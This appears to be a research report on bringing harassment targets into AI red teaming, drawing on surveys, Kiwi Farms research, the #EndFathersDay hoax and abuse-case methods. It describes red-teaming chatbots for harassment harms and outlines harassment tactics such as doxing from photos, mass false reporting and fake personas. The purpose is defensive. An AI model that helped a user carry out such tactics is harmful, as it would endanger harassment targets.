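# Bringing the expertise of online harassment targets into AI red teaming

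## What is AI red teaming, and why involve people who have been harassed?

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully, so that its developer can record the failure and fix it. The name comes from the military. During the Cold War, the US government formalized the use of a "red team" to play the enemy and look for holes in a plan, and computer security specialists later borrowed the term for staged break-ins. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) traces this history to the present, when OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all have red teams. The testers may be employees, contracted experts, volunteers or crowd workers paid to do small online tasks.

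Most red teaming is a loop in which someone writes an input, the model answers, someone judges the answer against a rule, and the developer acts on the result, perhaps by adding a filter, retraining the model or calling off the release. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British online safety regulator Ofcom, gives the example of a social media platform that wants to add a chatbot that makes images and video and is likely to be used by children. To test for the risk of pornography, the platform first looks up past incidents with similar chatbots and asks civil society groups how children tend to come across such material. It uses what it learns to design the attacks. If misspelled requests then get past the filter, the platform extends its list of prohibited prompts. Much of the useful knowledge in this example comes from people who have never trained a model.

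Red teaming is usually scored by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced output judged to break a rule. The score therefore depends on the rule and on who applies it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 26 interviews, and one interviewee defined a model failure as a case where "a human would say 'this shouldn't have happened.'" That definition does not specify whose judgment counts. People mostly agree on whether a model has leaked private information, but they can argue indefinitely about whether it has represented two viewpoints fairly. Official definitions have done little to settle such disagreements. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) found the account of red teaming in the October 2023 US executive order on AI "strikingly vague" because it left open which behaviours count as undesirable.

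People disagree about harassment, and coordinated harassment is even harder to agree on. Coordinated harassment is abuse of one person or group by many people who share information, a story or a plan. An Indian environmental journalist described a case in *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a survey report for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. Right-wing groups online called the journalist a traitor, thousands of WhatsApp forwards spread the accusation, and local activists stirred up by the posts confronted the journalist's relatives. Any one of those forwards, read alone, might pass for a rude political opinion. In this report, the *target* is the person being abused, here the journalist, and the *tested model* is the AI system in a red-teaming exercise.

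Online services employ *trust and safety* staff to write rules on such abuse, detect it, handle reports and change the product. Staff learn this work from training and from many case files. *Lived experience* is knowledge gained by going through something, rather than from training or study. A moderator who has closed ten thousand harassment reports knows a lot about harassment but may still not know what it is like to file one and hear nothing back. Some people have both kinds of knowledge.

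An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that he disliked calling content tests "red teaming" because the phrase "does cast our users as the adversary." That objection is much weaker for harassment, where the user may well be the adversary. The person harmed is not in the conversation, so the transcript will look like good service even when a model gives its user exactly what he asked for and helps him seriously harm someone else.

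### Three jobs a target could do

*Participatory red teaming* includes people from outside the technical team, especially those whom the model's failures would hurt. It overlaps with what *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls public red teaming, in which members of the public test a model under controlled conditions to complement the work of experts. A harassment target could do any of three quite different jobs in participatory red teaming.

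Red teaming involves three jobs. The first is choosing what to test. A red team has limited time, so somebody decides whether it spends the week testing requests for bomb recipes or requests for help pursuing a former partner. The second is attacking, which means writing inputs and adjusting them as the tested model responds. The third is judging, which means reading the answers and deciding which break a rule, or whether the rule itself has a gap.

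For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. They found a similar division into defining the task, creating the prompts and evaluating the model. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search problem, in which the tester covers as much of the space of possible prompts as they can and counts the successes. Someone must first decide what counts as a success, and a harassment target's view might differ most from an engineer's on that decision.

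How much anyone knows about the value of a target's contribution depends on the job:

- **Judging** has the best evidence, and it is modest. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that in-group testers (people who belonged to the group that the harmful output was about) rated the same conversations as more harmful than out-group testers did. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, take this as evidence of expertise from lived experience. It is certainly evidence of a difference. Whether the higher ratings are the more accurate ones is a further question, and there is no answer key.
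- **Attacking** has the study by Kim and colleagues themselves, in which 20 South Koreans who had faced a stereotype about graduates of regional universities turned that experience into attack strategies. All twenty belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study cannot show that outsiders would have done worse.
- **Choosing what to test** has mostly argument and analogy. Kim and colleagues cite medical professionals who joined red teams for healthcare AI and found clinical risks that the technical teams had overlooked. That is encouraging, though the doctors' knowledge came from professional training.

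Neither the DeepMind nor the Korean researchers recruited people because they had survived a harassment campaign. The DeepMind team matched testers by group membership, and the Korean team asked applicants about their experience of a stereotype. These are reasonable substitutes for some purposes, but they can select the wrong people. In the UN Women survey, 26.7% of the women said they had not experienced online violence in their work, so a red team that recruited women in public life by group alone would include a fair number without that experience. It would also miss every man who has been through a campaign.

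### The UN Women survey

The survey is the best reason to take up the question now. It ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in five languages, and the published figures come from 641 women in 119 countries: human rights defenders, activists, journalists, writers and other public communicators. Seventy per cent of them had experienced online violence in the course of their work. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results that December, and the April 2026 report added findings on image abuse, health and self-censorship.

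Most questions were optional, so the percentages do not all refer to the same women. Where Posetti and colleagues report how many women answered a question, that number is in brackets.

| What the women reported | All women | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted online violence | 23.8% (558) | 19.4% (314) | 28.2% (309) | 30.3% (119) |
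| Deepfakes or other manipulated images or video | 6% | 4.5% (353) | 8.4% (347) | 9.7% (124) |
| Self-censorship on social media | 41% | 45.3% (351) | 42.6% (329) | 49.6% (121) |
| Diagnosis of, or treatment for, anxiety or depression | 24.4% (626) | 24.7% (344) | 26% (335) | 38.7% (119) |
| Diagnosis of, or treatment for, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 12.8% (626) | 12.8% (344) | 14.9% (335) | 21.9% (119) |

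Women could pick more than one profession, so the last three columns overlap. The two health rows cover only conditions that the women linked to online violence. The 24.7% figure for anxiety and depression in UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* covers only journalists and media workers.

Together, the first two rows show that most of the women who reported AI-assisted abuse did not report manipulated images. 23.8% of 558 is about 133 women, while 6% of even the full 641 is fewer than 40. Most people hear "AI-assisted abuse" and think of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, now usually made with AI. The two reports give no breakdown of the other AI-assisted abuse, but a red team that tested only image generators would presumably miss a good deal of it.

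Still, the image problem alone is large. According to an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, a single app had produced over three million "nudified" pictures by January 2026 (cited in Posetti et al.).

The survey has several limits. UN Women and its partners distributed it through their own networks, from which it spread further, and Posetti and colleagues say the results are not generalizable. Women with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The AI question included the words "to the best of your knowledge", and a woman who receives two hundred hostile messages can't reliably tell which of them a model wrote, so the true share could be higher or lower. Most importantly, the definition of online violence covers everything from a single threatening email to an organised smear. Posetti and colleagues describe the abuse as "often deliberate and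 coordinated", but none of the percentages separates women who faced a campaign from those who faced one persistent man. The survey does show that many women in public life have already experienced AI-assisted abuse, but it did not cover whether they would make good red teamers.

### The case for including targets, and the doubts

Proponents make two arguments for involving people who have been harassed. The first is that subtle harms are, in the words of Kim and colleagues, "best recognized by those with lived experience", because people who have lived with a prejudice know its coded and polite forms, which outsiders may miss. The second is that those who bear the harm should help decide what counts as harm, whether or not their presence raises the number of failures found. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues join the two arguments: they argue that when a closed group negotiates the definition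 of harm, the result risks being narrow and out of touch with how people encounter the system.

If well-briefed outsiders found as many failures as targets do, that would weaken the argument that targets notice what others miss, but not the argument that targets should have a say. A company that cares only about finding failures has a reason to invite targets only as long as they find more than outsiders do.

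Both arguments were also developed around stereotypes, and applying them to harassment takes an extra step. Someone who has been through a harassment campaign has seen how it starts, spreads and gets around a platform's rules. This is knowledge of a process, whereas recognising a slur takes knowledge of content. It seems quite plausible that knowing the process would help a red team, perhaps most of all in choosing what to test. But choosing what to test is the job with the least evidence behind it, and the extension to harassment should not be presented as a finding.

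Some doubts apply to red teaming no matter who does it. Ofcom points out that tests in a controlled setting do not fully replicate real use and that human reviewers, especially inexperienced ones, misjudge outputs. Inviting targets of harassment does not remove either problem. Someone who knows harassment intimately may still be new to assessing a chatbot.

Red teaming can also harm participants. Zhang and colleagues note that repeated exposure to hateful or violent content has psychologically harmed crowd workers and content moderators, and a red teamer has to help produce the content before reading it. The Korean participants reported stress and darker thoughts about their own group, but also a stronger sense of agency. The risk may well be greater for harassment targets. Roughly one in eight of the women who answered the survey's health question reported PTSD linked to online violence,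 and these women are among the people whose knowledge a red team would most want. Schwartz and colleagues hold that psychological protections must be in place before anyone enrols, which is surely the minimum.

The last doubt is tokenism. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that the perspectives of affected communities are often "absent or tokenized", and that organisers tend to consult people without giving them power over decisions. Singh and colleagues saw a version of this at public red-teaming events, which invited people to evaluate systems that companies had already built. A harassment target who joins at that stage can still attack the model and judge its answers, but somebody else has usually decided what the exercise is about.

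## What do targets learn from a coordinated campaign?

The case for letting targets choose what to test depends on their knowing how a campaign runs. No study seems to have measured that knowledge directly. The available evidence consists of research on a forum where attackers organise, a catalogue of attack types, and a few cases in which targets worked out what was happening and wrote it down. Together, this is fairly good evidence that targets notice things a company's staff would miss, though some of the best of it concerns what people know from belonging to a group rather than from being harassed.

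### How a campaign grows on Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose users single people out, collect information about them and mock them. Fortune (2022) reported that its founder started it as a wiki for harassing one transgender woman, and that its users later targeted others, mostly people active online who are transgender or autistic or have a mental health condition.

*Stoking the Flames* analysed 231 threads from the forum and found that campaigns go through three phases. First, someone introduces a target and starts a story about that person. The network then decides whether to take up the story. If it does, other users respond and keep adding to it.

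Suppose a thread accuses a little-known video streamer of faking an illness. Users stop posting if nobody cares, but if they like the story, one of them digs out an old post that seems to contradict the streamer, another finds a sister's profile, and a week later the thread is about the whole family. This hypothetical thread grows in a typical way. The network added material to the story in at least 80% of the threads (about 185).

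The researchers call their model Continuous Narrative Escalation. In this model, users repeatedly add new information to the existing story (narrative continuation), and the harassment gets worse as a result (escalation). The model implies that a campaign depends on new material from almost any source, and a target who complains may supply some. The researchers also read 100 threads about takedown requests, in which users discussed abuse reports the site had received, and found that users turned the requests into further episodes of the story.

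Targets can't easily avoid reporting abuse to the site that hosts it, even though this can make things worse. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hate sites evade the censor*, by Cambridge security researchers, explains that the usual takedown procedure requires a complainant to contact the site's operator first, and that the operator of Kiwi Farms publishes the complaints.

The study covers a single, unusually dedicated forum. Its threads show what users wrote to each other, not what reached the target. The causal part of the model is harder to establish than the rest, because a person whom users find entertaining would presumably attract both more information and more harassment.

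In some campaigns, according to Tech.co's *Online Abuse Follows a 14-Step Pattern*, communities begin to act on a grievance before they have settled on anyone to blame, then go after whoever is most visible or vulnerable. In Gamergate, the harassment of women connected with video games that began in 2014, members of the anonymous message board 4chan had been spreading an ex-partner's gossip about the game designer Zoë Quinn. According to MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, the movement took off only when the actor Adam Baldwin shared a video about Quinn with the Gamergate hashtag. News coverage followed, and over the next month the cycle of accusation and celebrity amplification repeated with other women.

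*I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of harassment against researchers, found similar amplifiers, mostly journalists, politicians and prominent political voices. The amplifier accuses someone of a moral wrong, and the amplifier's followers harass that person. The study treats whether the accusation is true, whether the outrage is genuine, and whether anyone coordinated the attacks as separate questions. Some attackers used an ideological crowd mainly to protect themselves.

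### Seven types of attack

A campaign can combine many kinds of abuse. *SoK* (Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, 2021) reviews over 150 research papers and news articles and sorts the attacks in them into seven types. It was written for computer security specialists, so it examines what each attack needs to work.

They used seven criteria. The first two are whether the attacker wants the target to see the attack and whether he wants an audience to see it. The third is whether the attack uses media such as text or images. The other four are whether the attacker must be able to deceive an audience, deceive an authority such as the police or a platform's moderators, get amplification (many people or machines acting at once), or gain privileged access to information, an account or a device.

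| Attack type | What sets it apart | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Text or images for the target or an audience; no special capability | Bullying, threats, hate speech, sexual harassment |
| Content leakage | Privileged access to private material, which the attacker shows or threatens to show to an audience | Doxing (publishing someone's personal information), outing, leaking real intimate images |
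| Overloading | Amplification that the target has to deal with | Mass hostile replies, floods of notifications, knocking a website offline |
| False reporting | Deception of an authority | False abuse flags; swatting, in which a false emergency call sends police to the target's address |
| Impersonation | Deception of an audience through text or images | Fake profiles, spoofed messages, synthetic pornography |
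| Surveillance | Privileged access and nothing else | Tracking, spyware, reading someone's accounts |
| Lockout and control | Privileged access that the attacker uses to interfere with the target's life, without text or images | Deleting messages, locking someone out of an account, tampering with smart-home devices |

Toxic content is the only category in the table that consists entirely of nasty messages. A false abuse report can be perfectly polite, and a fake profile may contain nothing that would offend a stranger. A red team that scored a chatbot only on hateful output would therefore miss most of the categories. The scheme also splits intimate image abuse (making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent) between two categories. Thomas and colleagues count a leaked real photograph as content leakage, because the attacker needs access to it, and an AI-made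 one as impersonation, because the attacker needs a believable fake.

The scheme is less useful for seeing how attacks fit together. Thomas and colleagues note that people who flood a target may use toxic or leaked material, but the table doesn't show the order in which attacks happen, which is a large part of what defines a campaign. They also don't claim that their list of attacks is exhaustive.

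### The #EndFathersDay hoax

On the Friday before Father's Day in 2014, Shafiqah Hudson, a Black feminist, saw a tweet from an account she didn't know. The writer, apparently a Black woman, wanted to end Father's Day because white women were stealing "our good black mens". Hampton (2019) reported in *The Black Feminists Behind #YourSlipIsShowing* that both the grammar and the idea felt too cartoonish to be real.

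Hudson described what she noticed next in a 2020 podcast interview, which Todd (2024) replayed in *Rest in Power Shafiqah Hudson, creator of #YourSlipIsShowing* after Hudson's death. The account looked about two days old and tweeted only about the hashtag. A search turned up similar accounts, none of which Hudson recognised. That was odd because people in the Black women's community on Twitter generally knew everyone, or knew somebody who had met them. The accounts also expressed opinions that no Black feminist she could think of would hold.

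The impostors also got the language wrong. In African American English, "be" can mark a habit, so "she be working" means that she usually works, whether or not she is working now. The impostors used "be" as a sort of future tense.

The photographs and jargon were also cues. BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Outing Hundreds Of Twitter Users Believed To Be 4chan Trolls* noted that one suspected fake used a picture of a BuzzFeed writer. Some accounts used photos of people who Hudson knew weren't on Twitter, according to a summary of Hampton's article in MetaFilter's *The Black Feminists Who Saw the Alt-Right Threat Coming* (2019). Hudson also listed the impostors' tactics, including making a beginner's activist statement in advanced activist vocabulary.

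None of these cues proves much alone, since many people who joined Twitter that week were real and many real activists write badly. Only someone who knew the community could spot several cues at once and feel sure.

Hudson asked her followers what was going on, and someone suggested 4chan. I'Nasah Crockett, another Black feminist on Twitter, searched the web and found the 4chan post that laid out the hoax. It was part of a year-long plan that Crockett (2014) described in *Raving Amazons*. 4chan users would pose as Black women and members of other marginalised groups, join their communities, study how they worked and then "wage hashtag war". The participants called the plan Operation: Lollipop. Vice's *What the Internet's Most Infamous Trolls Tell Us About Online Feminism* traced it back to August 2013 and reported that one fake account had gathered more than 9,000 followers.

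By then, #EndFathersDay and a companion hashtag had drawn more than 40,000 mentions in a day, as Alfonso (2014) reported in *#EndFathersDay is the work of 4chan, not feminists*. Fox News had presented the hoax tweets as real feminist opinion.

Hudson responded with her own hashtag, #YourSlipIsShowing. An aunt in the American South might say this to someone whose underskirt is showing, and Hudson liked the idea that the impostors wouldn't understand it. People who suspected an account posted its handle with the tag. StayHipp explains that anyone who came across the account later could search for the handle and tag together to see whether someone had already called it out. Crockett and others added screenshots of the planning on 4chan. Hudson called the screenshots "receipts" because they would survive if the impostors deleted their tweets. Within days, well-known members of the community believed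 they had found over 200 fake accounts, and activists were using the tag to organise blocking them.

Nobody seems to have verified the 200 accounts. BuzzFeed News wrote at the time that it was unclear how connected they were, and any mistake on the list would have put a real woman under suspicion. A careless list can therefore help the attackers. Crockett saved a comment from a 4chan user who was pleased that a "witch hunt" had begun, in which people would now take any account for a fake unless it belonged to a college-educated white woman.

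Twitter did very little, by Hudson's account. She said that she and others repeatedly reported the accounts to Twitter's support staff and to Jack Dorsey, later the company's chief executive, and that support apologised and said it was unable to act. After looking into the technology, she concluded that Twitter had tools that could stop the accounts but did not use them, because its business depended on the number of accounts and the amount of interaction. She thought the company took about two and a half years to address the problem seriously. Hudson's description of the replies is first-hand and deserves considerable weight. Her explanation of Twitter's motive is an inference, since she could not see what its staff knew.

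The two women also judged the outcome differently. Hudson said that they had exposed and ended the hoax early. About two weeks after it, Crockett wrote that the attackers had succeeded. She said this was because they had exploited hostility towards Black women within mainstream feminism, and because people had come to accept the stalking of Black women online as normal. BuzzFeed News reported that by the Monday, 4chan users had a new plan to pose as feminists of different races and argue over which of them benefited from white privilege.

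Hudson and Crockett spotted the fakes because they belonged to the community the fakes imitated. They didn't need to have survived an earlier campaign to notice that the grammar was wrong. The case therefore supports recruiting red teamers by group membership, as the DeepMind researchers did, at least as strongly as it supports recruiting people who have been harassed. Going through the campaign taught Hudson and Crockett other things, such as where the attackers planned, what evidence to save, and how little a report to Twitter achieved.

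### Five kinds of knowledge, and what a company sees instead

Targets in these cases learned about five things: the order of events, coded language and false personas, how abuse moves between services, how reporting tools are misused, and facts that look harmless until someone combines them. This grouping is inferred from the cases, and no study has tested it.

Targets learn that the flood of messages comes late in a campaign. It follows a thread, an accusation or a celebrity's post, and another round will come if anything new turns up. Targets often miss the beginning and have to piece it together afterwards. A moderator usually first sees the campaign in the middle, as a queue of reports about separate messages. Marwick and Caplan (2018) observe in *Drinking male tears* that popular discussion treats online harassment as the misconduct of individuals, even though groups regularly encourage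 and instigate it. A reporting form that accepts one message at a time reflects the same assumption.

Coded language and false personas are hard for a company to spot because the accounts look normal. To someone at Twitter without Hudson's background, an #EndFathersDay account would have looked like a new user with strong opinions. Gamergate supporters would even have looked like good customers by the usual measures of engagement. *Measuring #GamerGate* (2017) analysed 1.6 million tweets from 340,000 users and found that people tweeting about Gamergate posted more than random users and had more friends and followers. Twitter was also less likely to suspend them, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of detecting harassment.

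A campaign's move from one service to another is probably the hardest part to see from inside a company. *#TrollTracker* (2018), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, traced how American far-right users targeted the journalist Luke O'Brien that year on three services. On Twitter, some comments predicted harassment without calling for it, while others urged people to contact O'Brien's employer and gave out telephone numbers. Users of Gab, which had looser rules, called openly for stalking and violence. On 4chan, users tried to find O'Brien's home address.

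A Twitter moderator who read one of the "oblique" comments that DFRLab describes would have had little reason to remove it, because the threat was on Gab and the search was on 4chan. *Understanding the Phases and Themes of Coordinated Online Aggression Attacks*, which summarises a decade of research, describes the same split between platforms in attacks that 4chan users launched on YouTube and Zoom. The target receives all of it, though, so they are well placed to connect a strange phone call with a rude tweet. An AI company whose chatbot helps with one part of an attack is in much the same position as Twitter, but with even less context.

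Harassers can use reporting tools as weapons. Thomas and colleagues cite a far-right group in Israel that used Facebook's reporting tools to get a rival's account suspended and to report images of his children. Enough false flags may trigger an automated system that removes the post or account without anyone looking closely. Swatting uses false reports to the police in a similar way; the FBI reported roughly 400 cases in 2013, and one in 2017 was fatal. According to Mother Jones, when Kiwi Farms users learned that an 18-year-old with learning disabilities made friends online, they worked to get her social media accounts closed. To the platform, a campaign of false reports looks like many concerned users complaining about one troublesome account. The person who lost the account knows the reports are false but may have no working way left to say so.

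Targets also learn that harmless-looking facts can reveal where they are. Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian transgender activist targeted by the forum Kiwi Farms, moved to a hotel to get away from her harassers and posted a picture of her cat on the bed to let her followers know she was all right. Anyone reviewing the post at a social media company would have seen only a cat. Forum users identified the hotel from the picture, Fawn wrote in a student newspaper, and pizzas in Sorrenti's name began to arrive there, which is how she learned that the forum had found her.

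Doxing often exposes the same sort of everyday detail. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 4,500 cases in which 90% exposed a postal address, 60% a phone number and 53% a personal email address. A target's neighbours may know all three, but these details become dangerous when a hostile crowd has them and a reason to use them. A chatbot user who asks which hotel a photograph shows may well be planning a holiday, but a person who has been found that way is more likely than most to consider that the user may be trying to track someone down.

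### What targets miss

Targets learn all of this from being attacked, usually in one campaign. In a survey that Thomas and colleagues ran in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018, 48% of people reported some form of online abuse. Of those, 43% had experienced only one of the listed forms and 65% no more than two. Few of them had faced anything like Gamergate, since only 5% of all respondents reported sustained harassment or bullying. Targets of large campaigns have probably seen more variety, but a red team with one target on it would still learn about only that person's campaign and might mistake its peculiarities for general rules.

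Recruiters could also rely on stereotypes of who faces harassment, which Thomas and colleagues warn against. Men in the survey reported slightly more abuse overall than women (49% against 46%) and more physical threats, while women reported much more sexual harassment and stalking. A panel chosen by stereotype would know about a narrower range of attacks.

Targets can't see some of the information about a campaign. Hudson complained that Twitter had no interest in investigating, say, twenty accounts that shared one IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Hudson could tell that the accounts were lying about who they were, but only Twitter's staff could have seen the shared address and checked whether the same person was running them. A few targets do find technical evidence themselves. Overland reported that Liz Fong-Jones, an activist whom Kiwi Farms users have targeted,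 found that the site was using internet addresses from an Australian company and asked Australia's online safety regulator to act. Most people who have been through a campaign couldn't do that and shouldn't be expected to.

Targets may also be wrong about who is attacking them. In 2015 somebody impersonated the Australian feminist Caitlin Roper and bought promoted tweets in her name that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Men's rights groups were natural suspects because they had attacked Roper before, but Fortune (2015) could not identify the culprit. Online crowds are worse at telling who is an attacker. In *GamerGate's Archvillain Is Really A Trolling Sketch Comedian*, Bernstein describes Jan Rankowski, a satirist who posted a video mocking Gamergate supporters. People mistook him for a real supporter and harassed him much as Gamergate's targets had been harassed.

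The web page for the original podcast, *How Black women tried to save Twitter* (Todd, 2020), calls the #EndFathersDay accounts "an army of bots", while the 4chan posts point to people running fake profiles by hand. The difference matters to a red team because people and automated networks have different abilities and need different defences.

Insiders miss things too. Operation: Lollipop had been running for about ten months before Hudson noticed it, and Vice reported that quite a few of the fakes had fooled real feminists and their allies. The women who exposed the accounts caught the crude ones, and nobody knows how many careful ones they missed. The Outline's *Black feminists on Twitter prove yet again we need to listen to them* says that few people outside the community realised at the time that the operation was coordinated, but Alfonso, a reporter at the Daily Dot, did not need to be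 a target to trace it to 4chan while the hashtags were still new. Alfonso's article does lack the list of individual accounts and the explanation of how to recognise them.

Knowledge of tactics also goes out of date, some of it faster than the rest. In August 2019 a 4chan user called on others to impersonate Jewish people, and participants set up dozens of fake Twitter accounts, many of them posing as rabbis. *Operation My Fellow Jews* (Fagan, 2021) records that Twitter suspended the accounts quickly, but not before they had posted inflammatory material. Someone who remembered similar campaigns from 2014 would have recognised the plan at once but wrongly predicted Twitter's response.

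The cues for spotting fake accounts are the most outdated part of what targets learned. An attacker can pass the check on joining dates by using an old account, and can use an AI-generated face instead of stealing a photograph that somebody might recognise. A current language model can also use the habitual "be" correctly. A red team that asked Hudson's community for help today would learn more by asking what a stranger posing as a member would still get wrong than by using the 2014 list of giveaways.

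## Why do engineers miss these attacks, and how do abuse cases help?

Security engineers usually start by asking how an outsider could get into a system. They look for weak passwords, or bugs that let an attacker do something the designers never allowed. Harassers seldom need either. They usually have ordinary accounts and hurt people with features that work as designed, so an engineer who checks those features for faults will find nothing wrong. Only three of the seven attack types that Thomas and colleagues describe depend on privileged access.

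In March 2021 the workplace messaging service Slack began letting users invite anyone to connect, even someone at another company, and include a personal message. Marketplace's *How to imagine the worst possible use of your product* (2021) reported that this let anyone who knew your email address send you abuse. Slack promptly removed the option to add a message.

Bank transfers have the same weakness. A transfer usually has a description field, which most people use for words like "rent" or "dinner". A man whose former partner has blocked him everywhere else can repeatedly send her one cent with a threat in that field. In 2020 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reported that thousands of its customers had received small deposits with apparently abusive messages. An ordinary fraud check would allow these payments, because the sender is using his own money and the recipient isn't losing any.

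Security researchers were slow to treat online abuse as their problem. Wei (2025), in *Against Online Abuse and Toward Sociotechnical Security & Privacy*, notes that USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, first listed online abuse in its call for papers in 2021. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy followed in 2022, eight years after Gamergate began.

### How Twitter weakened its block button

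In 2013 Twitter made blocking work like muting, so that a blocked user disappeared from your screen but could still read and share your posts. Until then, blocking someone had also stopped them from retweeting you (sharing your posts with their own followers). Twitter had a decent reason for the change, because harassers sometimes retaliated against people who blocked them.

The security specialist Leigh Honeywell explained what Twitter had missed. Harassers often retweet a target to show the post to their friends, who may then join in. The Nexus of Privacy's *A trip down memory lane*, by the technologist Jon Pincus, turns this into a small *threat model*, a structured account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what would stop them. The model is a tree in which one way to harass people is to flood them with messages, and one way to flood them is to recruit others, either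 by sending them a link or by retweeting the target. Blocking had stopped harassers from retweeting the target, and the change let them do it again. Twitter reversed the change after users objected strongly.

Some commentators defended the new version. They argued that the old block had given people a false sense of security, since a determined harasser could always copy a post by hand or open another account. Honeywell replied that this ignored how well the block worked against lazy and opportunistic harassers. That reply seems right, and it matters even more for coordinated harassment, because most people in a pile-on put in very little effort and a small obstacle could keep many of them out.

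A few years later Twitter made a similar mistake. Harassers had been creating lists with offensive names and adding people to them, because each person added got a notification containing the list's name. Twitter stopped the notifications but overlooked why people might want them, and soon had to reverse the change. One reason is probably that a target may want to know when a stranger has put them on a list.

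Leslie Miley, a former Twitter engineer, said that the people making the decisions had not faced abuse themselves, and that the service would have been different if people who had were involved. A user called LeslieMac suggested that ten paid Black women with more than 5,000 followers each would prevent such mistakes. Miley's criterion is mainly experience of abuse, while LeslieMac's is group membership and visibility. The two would often select the same people, but not always, and Twitter seems to have tried neither. Honeywell didn't know what consultation Twitter had carried out before the 2013 change, but inferred from the size of the reaction that it had not been enough. Someone may also have warned the company and been overruled.

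### Abuse cases and the methods that grew out of them

An *abuse case* is a short description of how someone could use a product's features to hurt another person. Software engineers had long written "use cases", each of which describes one complete interaction with a system, such as checking a bank balance at a cash machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted the format to describe interactions that end in harm to the system, one of its users, or anyone else with a stake in it.

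Three of their rules suit harassment surprisingly well, considering that their worked example was a teaching laboratory.

- An abuse case has to run all the way to the harm. If an intruder sees a secret key, that isn't yet an abuse case; if he then posts the key on a public website, it is.
- The description should include the least privilege that an attacker would need. For a harasser this is often an ordinary account, which tells the team at once that better passwords won't help.
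- An abuser who is also a legitimate user gets a separate entry. A student who might steal another student's homework appears as "Malicious Student", with resources, skills and long-term objectives of his own. McDermott and Fox remark that some customers are very sensitive about discussing threats from insiders. A social media company might be just as sensitive about describing its customers as attackers.

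Sindre and Opdahl (2000), in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*, proposed the "misuse case", which is similar to the abuse case. They drew misuse and normal use in the same diagram, where McDermott and Fox had kept them separate, so that a line could show which ordinary feature an attacker relied on. In their follow-up paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they call this step important because many threats need little more than a system's normal functions. The paper also has a detailed template, with fields for the misuser's profile, the people at risk, the worst outcome and the points at which the system could prevent or detect the misuse.

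The follow-up paper distinguishes stating that something must not happen, which is a requirement, from deciding how to prevent it, which is design. Someone who has been harassed can therefore contribute a good misuse case without knowing how to build the defence. The paper also points out that the cost of a feature includes the cost of protecting people from it. If a feature is merely useful and the protection is expensive, the team may do better to drop the feature.

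Neither paper tested whether the method finds threats that a team would otherwise miss. Sindre and Opdahl had tried theirs on small examples and wanted trials in industry. Their review *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (2008) covers later extensions and some empirical evaluations. The early examples also concern stolen card details and copied coursework, not a crowd that wants to drive somebody offline. McDermott and Fox tell engineers to check with users and customers that they haven't overlooked a critical abuse, but the target of a hate campaign may be neither a user nor a customer.

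Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, addressed the problem of harmed outsiders in his 2019 conference talk *Abusability Testing*. The term means checking before release how a product that works as designed could be used for harm. In an interview that MacSurfer carried, Soltani said that the big companies' abuse teams were often reactive and relied largely on users to report bad behaviour. He wanted firms to do what they had done for security in the 2000s, when they hired specialists, made checks a routine part of development and paid outsiders to attack their products. This approach gives abuse cases a budget and a deadline, so that teams write them before launch rather than after people have been hurt.

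Soltani also observed that the victims of this kind of abuse often have no relationship with the company, so they can't accuse it of deceiving them. His examples of good practice limited a feature without removing it. WhatsApp, for instance, restricted mass forwarding but kept its encryption. He suggested that companies consult academics, futurists and science fiction authors, but he didn't include people who had already been through the abuse, which is odd, since they are not hard to find.

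Targets have a more central role in "social threat modeling", Pincus's provisional name for work that he and Shireen Mitchell, of the group Stop Online Violence Against Women, presented in 2017. The Nexus of Privacy's *Social threat modeling* contrasts it with a standard guide from the Open Web Application Security Project. Engineers following the guide break an application into components, identify the data that need protecting, and study the boundaries between running processes, but the guide has very little on the people who use the application. Mitchell and Pincus start with people and look at the product from the perspective of different identities. Pincus later refined their harassment model with Kelly Ireland and tried the approach on a sex education platform.

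That is a short record, and Pincus's list of related work contains a reason for doubt. When Twitter introduced audio tweets, the researcher Casey Fiesler identified major opportunities for abuse in a few minutes of analysis. If a knowledgeable outsider can do that, a company may be missing many of these attacks simply because nobody there has taken a few minutes to look for them. Pincus himself says the technique is no substitute for a diverse team or a fair distribution of power within it.

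Wei's dissertation adds evidence about the abusers. Wei's "sociotechnical threat modeling" identifies who commits a kind of abuse, why, and how, in a particular setting. One study looked at TikTok videos in which people advised each other on secretly tracking partners and children or reading their messages, usually to control a relationship. Another used interviews with schoolteachers about pupils who use AI to make sexual images of other people. The threat models therefore drew on abusers' own advice and on professionals who know the likely abusers, rather than targets' accounts. Wei used targets' accounts in a separate study of Reddit posts by people seeking help after image-based sexual abuse.

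These sources probably complement each other, because a man who posts a tracking tip knows how the trick works but may never find out what it did to his partner. Wei also found that existing remedies, such as online safety guides, put an undue burden on individuals. An abuse case whose only defence is "the target can change their privacy settings" puts the same burden on the target.

### What Reddit's moderators saw

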